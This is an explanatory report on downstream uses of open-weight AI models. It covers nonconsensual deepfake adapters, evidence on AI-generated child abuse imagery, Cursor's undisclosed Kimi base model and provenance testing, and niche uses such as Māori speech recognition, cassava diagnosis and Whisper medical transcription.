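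Uploads rose sharply in August 2024, when Black Forest Labs released Flux. By December, 44% of the month's Flux adapters in the Civitai sample depicted identifiable people. This is partly because such adapters need little data and training time. Some uploaders reported using as few as 20 pictures of a person, and a video tutorial advertised a training time of 15 minutes on a graphics card with 24 GB of memory, which some gaming cards have. The researchers didn't test the 15-minute figure, but a hobbyist could manage even several hours of training.

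### What names, tags and downloads prove

A model's name is good evidence of whom it depicts. Its tags are weaker evidence of what the uploader wanted it for.

| Tag | "Celebrity" models with the tag | Share |
|---|---|---|
| "sexy" | 4,998 | 14.5% |
| "nude" | 77 | 0.2% |
| "nsfw" | 46 | 0.1% |

These figures probably understate how often the models were intended for sexual content. At the time, Civitai prohibited suggestive pictures of real people on its pages but did not clearly prohibit models that could make them. An uploader could keep such a model online by leaving out the word "nude", which might attract moderators' attention. In the hand-labelled sample, only 257 of the 2,081 deepfake models had a name that signalled sexual content, usually because the person depicted performed in adult films.

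Some adapters have other uses, such as parody or fan art. The same file can produce a portrait or a pornographic picture, depending on what the user types, so the presence or absence of a "sexy" tag doesn't establish whether an adapter is used to make sexual images.

Downloads of these adapters are probably better evidence of human demand than downloads of a small language model, because automated software tests are unlikely to download an adapter that depicts an actress. They still don't measure how many people used the files or how many pictures they made.

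Download counts also exclude people who made pictures on Civitai's own servers, paying with a site currency called Buzz, according to 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off*. Civitai could in principle log each of these requests, as a closed model's developer can.

The number of adapters does not equal the number of people harmed, because several may depict the same person and some may never have produced a sexual picture. Publishing an adapter of someone who never agreed to it is arguably a harm in itself, and if so, the count is a much closer measure of harm. Hawkins and colleagues found no sign of consent on any of the Hugging Face pages they examined.

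### What people asked an image editor to do

In *Unmoderated by Design*, Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026) of AI Forensics, a European research group, obtained data much closer to a usage log. They published their own image-editing demos on Hugging Face Spaces, where visitors can try a model in a web browser. For a week, the demos recorded visitors' requests and returned an error message instead of a picture.

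After removing duplicates, the researchers had 1,081 requests in 33 languages. A language model sorted them, and the researchers checked a subset by hand. They classed 73% as sexual, and 83% of those were requests to undress or otherwise sexualise a person in the visitor's picture. These made up about 655 requests, or 61% of the total, and 95% of them targeted women. About 53 of the sexual requests (6.7%) involved a minor.

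The demos' pages did not advertise sexual use. A reader of their descriptions would have expected people to remove backgrounds and restore old photographs, which was what most of the other requests were for. A general-purpose label is therefore poor evidence that people use an image tool harmlessly.

Recognisable people appeared in only 3.6% of requests. An image editor of this kind works from whatever picture the visitor supplies, so someone who wants to humiliate a classmate or former partner doesn't need an adapter, and a count of adapters will miss most such victims. Bouchaud and Semenzin couldn't tell how many of the unknown people were real, since some of the pictures may have been AI-generated.

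The 61% is also a share of requests, not visitors. To protect privacy, the researchers recorded no accounts or addresses, so someone who reworded a request ten times after seeing the error would count ten times. The demos may also attract people whom stricter commercial services have turned away. The researchers consider 73% a lower bound for comparable demos because theirs weren't marketed as sexual, but repeated attempts could have raised the figure.

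Hugging Face runs these demos on its own machines, so it can check requests to them, which it can't do once someone has downloaded an adapter. The researchers had a language model review the code of popular image and video demos. Only 3% of the demos showed signs of screening the output, and none screened the requests.

### Where Civitai's files went

Civitai restricted content depicting real people in 2025 under pressure from payment companies. It first made this content harder to find and stopped creators from earning money on it, as 404 Media's *Civitai Is Banning AI Generated Incest and Diapers* reported. In late May it banned models made to depict real people, including those for harmless images as well as sexual ones. The company also cited new laws in the United States and Europe, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*.

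Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic, researchers at the University of Zurich, found that Civitai then deleted at least 50,000 models of real people. This agrees well with the Oxford count. Nearly 2,400 new "Celebrity" models appeared in December 2024, and five more months at that rate would have brought the total to

34,439 + 5 × 2,400 = 46,439.

Untagged models could easily account for the rest.

Uploaders had a short period to retrieve their files, and many moved them to Tensor.Art, a similar site. 404 Media (2025) reported that by July Tensor.Art had also restricted models of celebrities, again because of payment companies. Other users organised an archive on Hugging Face. A reporter using the Zurich researchers' list of deleted models found more than 5,000 of them there, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*.

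The copies had generic names such as "Test model", so searching Hugging Face for the person's name would not have found them. The reporter traced them through a separate index and their hashes. A hash is a short code computed from a file's contents, so identical files have the same hash whatever their names. Hugging Face could also use hashes to check its files against the list of deleted models, although changing even one byte of a file changes its hash.

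The move to Hugging Face removed much of the evidence that the Oxford study had relied on. Uploaders on Civitai gained an audience by naming the person depicted, but the archivists who put the same weights on Hugging Face had reason to hide the name. A repeat of the Oxford search on Hugging Face that summer would have missed these copies, and the number of deepfake models would have appeared to fall by more than it did.

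The 5,000 copies were about a tenth of the models that Civitai deleted. Some of the others may be on private drives or other sites, and people may not have saved the least popular ones. The ban probably reduced casual use, since a person now had to know about the archive to find a particular file. A better test would compare the 5,000 copies' total downloads with the same models' earlier downloads on Civitai, allowing for the two sites' different counting rules.

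Blocking files before anyone can copy them seems to work better than removing them afterwards. Civitai reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models optimised for child sexual abuse images and removing about 5 to 10 such models a month. Hawkins and colleagues found no models on the site intended to produce photorealistic pictures of minors. Offenders may have avoided a public site, but the same data included models depicting thousands of adult women, which suggests that enforcement made a difference.

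### Tools aimed at US political figures

Hugging Face has mostly acted after outsiders complained. In July 2025, journalists sent the company links to adapters for making sexual images of celebrities. It removed only some of them and left the main uploaders' accounts open, according to Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*.

Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* reports that in June 2026 one user was offering more than a dozen adapters for making nude pictures of people in and around politics, including sitting members of Congress and one of the country's most senior judges. Most of the uploaders from the previous year's investigation still had accounts, though some or all of their files were gone.

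The filenames included the name of the open image generator the adapters were made for, which people use mainly for pornography. They are therefore strong evidence of the intended model and purpose. They don't show that anyone used the adapters to make a picture, and Transformer gave no download figures.

These adapters violated Hugging Face's policy on consent, but US and British law at the time restricted the sharing of sexual deepfakes, not the distribution of tools for making them. Britain had passed a law against such tools, but it was not yet in force. An EU ban on AI systems for creating sexual images without consent was due to apply from 2 December 2026. In July the Joint Economic Committee (2026) of the US Congress published a letter asking Hugging Face what it would do about sexual deepfakes of women and children and citing an investigation by the magazine WIRED.

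### Abuse images and the models behind them

The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity whose analysts find and remove images of child sexual abuse, examines existing pictures for signs of how offenders made them. Its *Harm without limits* (2026) counts 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos of such abuse in 2025. Of these, 3,443 were videos, compared with 13 the year before.

Analysts identified 6,310 AI-generated images of child sexual abuse in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025 (Pandey, 2026, *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*). That is 2.8 times the average rate in 2025. The 2026 figure covers only still images, according to InternetUA's *Кількість створених ШІ зображень із насильством над дітьми* (2026).

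Analysts label a picture as AI-generated if, for example, it contains obvious mistakes, the victim identifies it as fake, or it shows a known victim in a scene that never took place, according to Euronews' *‘Infinite violations’* (2026). None of these signs shows which model made the picture, so the totals can include pictures from both open and closed models.

The foundation's evidence about open models comes from other observations:

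- One dark-web forum that analysts examined in December 2025 offered 202 models, including some that reproduced the likenesses of identified victims. These were files for members to download and run.
- Forum members discussed their tools and distrusted cloud services, which can keep records of what a user does.
- Some pictures contained metadata naming the model and adapters that produced them, though offenders can remove it.

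The foundation concludes that open models remain offenders' "tool of choice", which is well supported for the forums it watches. But people who use closed services may be less likely to join those forums, so we can't tell from them what share of all abuse images comes from open models. The foundation also notes that open video models became much more widely available in 2025, when the number of videos surged. Open models could have contributed to that surge, but closed video generators were improving at the same time.

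The totals don't measure all production either. The Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* explains that they depend partly on where analysts look and what the public reports. Analysts can see little of what is on encrypted networks and offline machines. One offender can also make many images of the same child, so the figure of 6,310 images is not a count of victims.

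British law now prohibits adapting a model to produce such images and sharing the result, according to InternetUA. A prosecutor who finds one of these models therefore has evidence of an offence even without an image made with it. The offence doesn't depend on how often somebody used the file, so the main weakness of adapters as evidence doesn't apply.

Reports from victims come closest to a count of people harmed. In the first half of 2026, a British service for under-18s received 420 reports involving sexual images that children believed somebody had faked or altered, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to the CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK*. The reports don't show whether the images came from an open model, a commercial app or ordinary editing software.

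## Products and niche uses built on open models

Image adapters have public pages that outsiders can search, but a company that builds a product on an open-weight model usually keeps its version private. Even the product's users may not know that it contains another developer's model.

### Cursor and Kimi K2.5

In March 2026 Anysphere, which makes the widely used AI coding program Cursor, released Composer 2 as its own model and mentioned no other developer's work in the announcement. A developer posting as Fynn identified the model it was built on within hours, according to VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model*. Fynn sent Cursor's requests through a proxy, a program that passes on network traffic and lets its owner read it. One request contained the model name "kimi-k2p5-rl-0317-s515-fast". Kimi K2.5 is an open-weight model from the Chinese company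 Moonshot AI, and "rl" commonly stands for reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results.

Cursor had blocked this kind of interception for its previous model, Composer 1.5, and soon did the same for Composer 2. Fynn's method would have failed if Cursor had done so before the launch or changed the internal name.

A model name in a request does not prove which model is running, but Cursor and Moonshot soon confirmed that the base was Kimi K2.5. In a post reproduced by Dataconomy, Lee Robinson of Cursor wrote that about a quarter of the computing behind the final model had gone into the base and the rest into Cursor's own training. Cursor co-founder Aman Sanger said it had been "a miss" not to mention Kimi. In a statement reprinted by Willison (2026), Moonshot congratulated Cursor and said that Cursor used Kimi K2.5 through Fireworks, a hosting service, under an authorised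 commercial partnership.

Kimi K2.5's licence requires some commercial products to display the model's name prominently, and cozypet pointed out in *What Cursor Didn't Say About Composer 2* that Cursor's interface showed only "Composer 2". Robinson replied that Cursor was following the licence. VentureBeat thought Cursor might not have met the attribution requirement at first.

Cursor's research team gave a fuller account in the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026). The team compared possible base models on how much they knew about programming, how well they kept track of changing values, how well they predicted Cursor's own code and how efficiently they would run. It chose Kimi K2.5, which has 1.04 trillion parameters but uses only 32 billion of them for each token. The team trained it further on a large collection of text, mostly code, and then by reinforcement learning on programming tasks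 in simulated Cursor sessions. In *A technical report on Composer 2*, Cursor's summary for general readers, Rush names the base model in the first paragraph.

Robinson's figure of a quarter is a share of computing, not a measure of how much of Composer 2's knowledge, or how many of its faults, came from Moonshot. Further training that uses three times as much computing as the original can change a model a great deal and still leave some of the original's behavior in place.

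Cursor later disclosed, unprompted, that Composer 2.5 used the same Kimi K2.5 weights and that the company was training a much larger model from scratch. SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor in August (Cursor, 2026), and the program has been called Grok Build since 30 November, according to *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (Bonifacic, 2026). Tracing where Kimi ended up would mean following changes of model, owner and product name within nine months.

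### Identifying a base model from its answers

Outsiders don't have Composer 2's weights to compare with Kimi's, so they can only study what the product sends back. Asking a model what it is is unreliable. The exposed server, for example, identified itself as ChatGPT.

The way a model splits text into tokens is more reliable evidence of its origin. Each developer's tokenizer, the software that does the splitting, has its own list of tokens, so one might divide a rare Finnish word into five tokens and another into eight. If a service reports token counts for billing, an outsider can send it a few dozen unusual strings and compare the counts with those from every open tokenizer. According to cozypet, Moonshot's head of pretraining reported that Composer 2's tokenizer was identical to Kimi's.

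Further training hardly weakens this test. A model learns a separate set of weights for each token, so a company that replaced the token list would have to retrain part of the model. But a match usually identifies only a model family, because developers reuse a tokenizer across versions. A company can also use another company's tokenizer for a model it trains from scratch.

The third approach is to compare answers statistically. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) developed a test of this kind in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*:

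1. Send the same prompts to the suspect model, its suspected parent and several unrelated models.
2. For each of the others, count how often its next token is the same as the suspect's.
3. Check whether the suspect agrees with the suspected parent more often than with any unrelated model, by a margin too large to be chance.

In two collections with more than 600 models in total, 90% to 95% of the models that the test flagged as derived were derived, and the test found 80% to 90% of all the derived models. The largest model tested had 4 billion parameters, and Kimi K2.5 is about 260 times that size. The 90% to 95% figure also depends on how many of the tested pairs are related, so a larger share of the matches would be false if someone compared a product with hundreds of possible parents.

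Further training weakens the test by making the child's answers less like the parent's. Suppose the suspect agrees with its suspected parent on a share *a* of *n* prompts, and with the closest unrelated model on a share *b*. The gap, measured in standard errors, is roughly

*z* = (*a* − *b*) ÷ √((*a*(1 − *a*) + *b*(1 − *b*)) ÷ *n*).

In an invented example with 1,000 prompts, where *a* is 60% and *b* is 50%, *z* is about 4.5, which is very unlikely to be chance. If heavy training lowers *a* to 52%, *z* falls to 0.9, which could easily be chance. The tester would then need about 25,000 prompts to reach 4.5 again, because a gap one fifth as large needs 25 times as many. A company would probably notice 25,000 unusual prompts from one account.

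Models that nobody has retrained are easier to recognise. Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2025) report in *LLMmap* that they could identify which of 42 model versions an application was using with over 95% accuracy by asking it eight well-chosen questions, even without knowing its hidden instructions. That result applies to a fixed list of known models, and a heavily retrained model like Composer 2 would be a new entry on it.

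A model trained from scratch on another model's answers can also match it statistically. A match is therefore a good reason to ask a company about its base model, but it is weaker evidence than the company's confirmation.

### What Airbnb and DoorDash told Congress

Investigators can also ask the companies directly. On 20 November, the House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) published the results of a seven-month inquiry into American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. The committees' Republican chairs, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, sent document requests to Anysphere, Airbnb and the food-delivery company DoorDash. The chairs' staff received briefings, written answers and records of the companies' internal tests.

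| Company | What it told the committees |
|---|---|
| Airbnb | Customised Qwen models help with about 80,000 exchanges with guests and hosts a day and summarise about 250,000 support cases and calls |
| DoorDash | Engineers downloaded or evaluated models from at least six Chinese developers; the company deployed 25 model families |
| Anysphere | Composer 2 has a Moonshot base model |

These figures appear in IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). Airbnb's are unusually useful because they measure how much the model is used. The 80,000 exchanges a day amount to about 29 million a year, and Airbnb presumably has records of them and of the complaints that followed. It could therefore calculate a failure rate as well as the developer of a closed model could. Alibaba, which made Qwen, couldn't calculate that rate because Airbnb runs its copies on American servers.

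DoorDash's count of 25 model families doesn't necessarily show heavy dependence. The company counted any family whose computing and operating costs had reached $5,000, so the total could be as low as $125,000. DoorDash estimated that replacing one model, which it had built into a larger system, could take six months, but said it could replace most of the others almost immediately.

Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer or signed a contract with one. Sales figures would therefore show nothing of this use.

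The committees picked companies whose use of Chinese models was already public. House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (2026) cites press reports about Composer 2 and a public statement by Airbnb. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said in October 2025 that the company's customer-service agent used 13 models and was "relying a lot" on Qwen, according to the Washington Examiner's *House GOP launches investigation into Airbnb over use of Chinese AI models*. The letter to DoorDash cited a post by one of the company's founders, according to Global Times' *US lawmakers' request for information from DoorDash* (2026).

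The three cases are therefore good evidence about those companies, but not about how common the practice is. The committees describe them as "illustrative, not exhaustive", according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). The committees also cite Chinese models' 41% share of downloads from the leading hub to support the wider claim that these models are common across the American economy. That figure doesn't show which downloads came from businesses, American or otherwise.

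Chesky had already answered the main accusation in May, saying that lawmakers were "misunderstanding" the technology and that Airbnb gave no data to Chinese companies, as Bloomberg Tax's *Airbnb’s Chesky Says US is ‘Misunderstanding’ Use of Chinese AI* (2026) reported. He added that Airbnb used American open models too, according to a longer version of the story at ArcaMax. The committees largely accept his point about data, since they agree that running a model in the United States greatly reduces the risk of sending user data to China. Their remaining concerns include hidden flaws in the models and the cost of replacing them later. None of the three companies immediately replied when Smalley asked about the finished report (*US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, 2026).

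The chairmen had acknowledged in their July letter to DoorDash that companies choose these models for their price, quality and flexibility (House Homeland Security Committee, *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation Into Security Risks*, 2026). Their twelve recommendations include an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product. With such a list, Cursor's customers would have learned about Kimi without anyone intercepting a request. Like the hub's family trees, which rely on honest uploaders, the list would depend on suppliers reporting their models honestly.

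### Speech recognition for te reo Māori

Small organisations also build on open AI, often for people whom commercial products don't serve. Te Hiku Media, a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, makes speech models for te reo Māori, the Māori language. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) notes that the language has almost no commercial market. Te Hiku uses a licence meant to keep the recordings with the communities that gave them.

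Te Hiku first needed recordings with matching text. In ten days, about 2,500 people read enough phrases aloud to produce 310 hours of speech, according to *A new vision of artificial intelligence for the people* (Hao, 2022). Te Hiku built an early speech recogniser with DeepSpeech, Mozilla's open-source software, and later used NeMo, Nvidia's open toolkit. Both are tools for training speech models, and published accounts of the project don't name a parent model. Te Hiku may have trained its models from scratch, in which case they would not be derivatives.

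Nvidia (2024) reported that the system transcribed te reo with 92% accuracy and speech mixing te reo and English with 82% accuracy. If those are shares of words, the transcripts would contain about 8 and 18 errors per 100 words, respectively. The figures come from the system's developers and Nvidia, whose hardware they used. The figures don't show how accuracy varies between dialects or between old and new recordings. There is also no reliable public count of users.

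Te Hiku works with many fluent speakers, who would be the first to notice an error. But an error in the transcript of an old interview could remain for years if people searched the transcript without playing the recording, and almost nobody outside the community could check the transcript.

### Cassava diagnosis without a connection

PlantVillage Nuru is a phone app that looks for disease on cassava leaves. Researchers at Penn State University developed it with the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization and agricultural research centres. A farmer points the camera at a leaf, and the phone analyses the picture without an internet connection.

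In *A Mobile-Based Deep Learning Model for Cassava Disease Diagnosis*, Ramcharan, McCloskey and colleagues (2019) started with a small image model, a MobileNet detector already trained to find everyday objects in photographs, and fine-tuned it on pictures of diseased leaves.

There is better field evidence for Nuru than for most niche uses. *Accuracy of a Smartphone-Based Object Detection Model* (Mrisho, Mbilinyi and colleagues, 2020) compared how well Nuru and people in East Africa identified two viral diseases and mite damage.

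| Who made the diagnosis | Correct |
|---|---|
| Nuru | 65% |
| Agricultural advisers | 40–58% |
| Farmers | 18–31% |
| Nuru, checking six leaves per plant | 74–88% |

Checking several leaves helps because an infected plant may not show clear symptoms on every leaf. Some of the study's authors had helped build the app. Its users may not check six leaves when nobody is watching, and its accuracy will have changed since 2020 if the developers have updated the model.

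An installation count would not show how many farmers use Nuru regularly or follow its advice. Because the diagnosis happens on the phone, the developers learn of it only if the app later sends a report. The farmer is the person most likely to notice a mistake, but often notices it too late. Brown streak disease, one of the two viral diseases, can rot the roots while the leaves look almost healthy. A farmer who finds the rot at harvest can't easily tell whether the app was wrong or the plant caught the disease after the check.

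### Medical notes made with Whisper

Whisper is a speech-recognition model whose weights OpenAI published in 2022. The company Nabla fine-tuned it on medical language and sold a tool that writes up conversations between doctors and patients. Burke and Schellmann (2024) of the Associated Press reported in *Researchers say an AI-powered transcription tool used in hospitals invents things* that more than 30,000 clinicians and 40 health systems were using the tool in October 2024, and that it had transcribed an estimated 7 million visits.

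Whisper sometimes writes sentences that nobody spoke. Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) measured this in *Careless Whisper*, using recorded interviews with people with and without aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. About 1% of the transcriptions contained an invented phrase or sentence, and 38% of these inventions were harmful, for example because they added violence or a false detail about a person. Long pauses made inventions more likely, so transcriptions of people with aphasia contained more of them.

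The 1% rate is for short segments of speech, and one visit contains many, so multiplying it by 7 million visits would not give the number of visits affected. The researchers also tested the base model, which Nabla had trained further. Nabla said it was working on the problem, so the rate for its medical version could be lower, but measuring it would require a separate test.

Such a test was hard for outsiders to run because Nabla deleted the original audio, citing data safety. Clinicians had to check and approve each note, so a doctor who remembered the visit well might catch an invented drug or symptom. A patient who later read the note might object, but nobody could check it against the recording. Nabla could count how many notes its system produced and how often doctors corrected them, but OpenAI had no access to either figure.

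### Surveys and discussion threads

Case studies can't show how common these uses are. In a 2026 survey commissioned by Mozilla, 79% of developers used open models and 71% used closed ones. Half used both, 29% used only open models and 21% used only closed ones. Those last three figures add up to 100%, so the percentages cover only developers who use at least one kind of model, not all developers.

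Developers in the survey were 12 percentage points less likely to have open models than closed ones in a working product. Among 1,411 respondents, 27% named computing costs as a challenge and 26% named security, privacy or legal compliance, while only 17% said that the models weren't good enough. Mozilla attributes the gap to tools rather than the models' ability. Mozilla also campaigns for open AI, but the gap it reports is unfavorable to open models.

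The survey counts developers, so a company with many of them can appear many times, while a broadcaster with two may not appear at all. Only 39 respondents were from Oceania, which includes New Zealand, so a percentage near 50% could be off by about 16 points either way. The survey would also give DoorDash's 25 model families no more weight than one engineer's side project.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Meet Users*, studied the discussion forums on Hugging Face's model pages. They began with 1,280 models that ranked high for likes, downloads or recent attention and kept the 60 with at least 50 discussion threads. Further checks left 38 models, 21 for text and 17 that also handle images or other media. Two people labelled the topics in each of 662 randomly sampled threads.

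For the text models, 28.3% of the topic labels concerned access and licensing, a particular problem with Llama because users must request permission. Another 11.5% concerned installing and running the model, compared with 19.6% for the multimedia models. Most of this discussion comes from people still trying to get a model to work, since people whose products run smoothly have little reason to post.

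Bias and content moderation account for only 4 of the 781 labels. This is weak evidence that users don't care about refusals, because Liu and colleagues excluded models whose forums were mostly political or non-technical. One of these was R1-1776, a version of DeepSeek-R1 that the company Perplexity had retrained to answer questions censored in China. The 50-thread minimum also removed about 95% of the candidates, and would almost certainly have excluded a cassava or te reo model.

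### Why the known examples are mostly successes

Te Hiku's models and the cassava app both appear in the opening letter of Mozilla's report, in which Mozilla's chief technology officer argues for open AI. For a letter like this, people choose examples that worked. Universities and charities also publicise successful pilots to attract funding, while a clinic that abandons a poor translation tool after a month has no reason to announce it.

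Outsiders can overestimate how often a niche use works if successes are publicised more often than failures. Suppose 1,000 organisations try a niche use and half of them fail. If 20% of the successes and 2% of the failures become public, outsiders will hear of 100 successes and 10 failures. About 91% of the projects they know of will have worked, compared with 50% of all projects.

Secret uses become public in other ways. The House committees found military uses in Chinese procurement records. A July tender for an army cyber-training facility required DeepSeek, and another project required models from four Chinese developers on a network with no internet connection. The committees also cite press reports that a DeepSeek model powered the hacking tool used against South Korean banks in September and October 2026. The first two uses became public because a buyer had to describe what it wanted.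 The third did because the break-ins were serious enough to investigate, and a failed attack with the same tool might never have been reported.

Funders could correct part of this bias cheaply. A foundation could list every project it supported that used an open model, name the base model, and check after two years which projects were still running. Researchers would then have a sample that included failed projects, though it would still leave out projects by private companies, armies and criminals.
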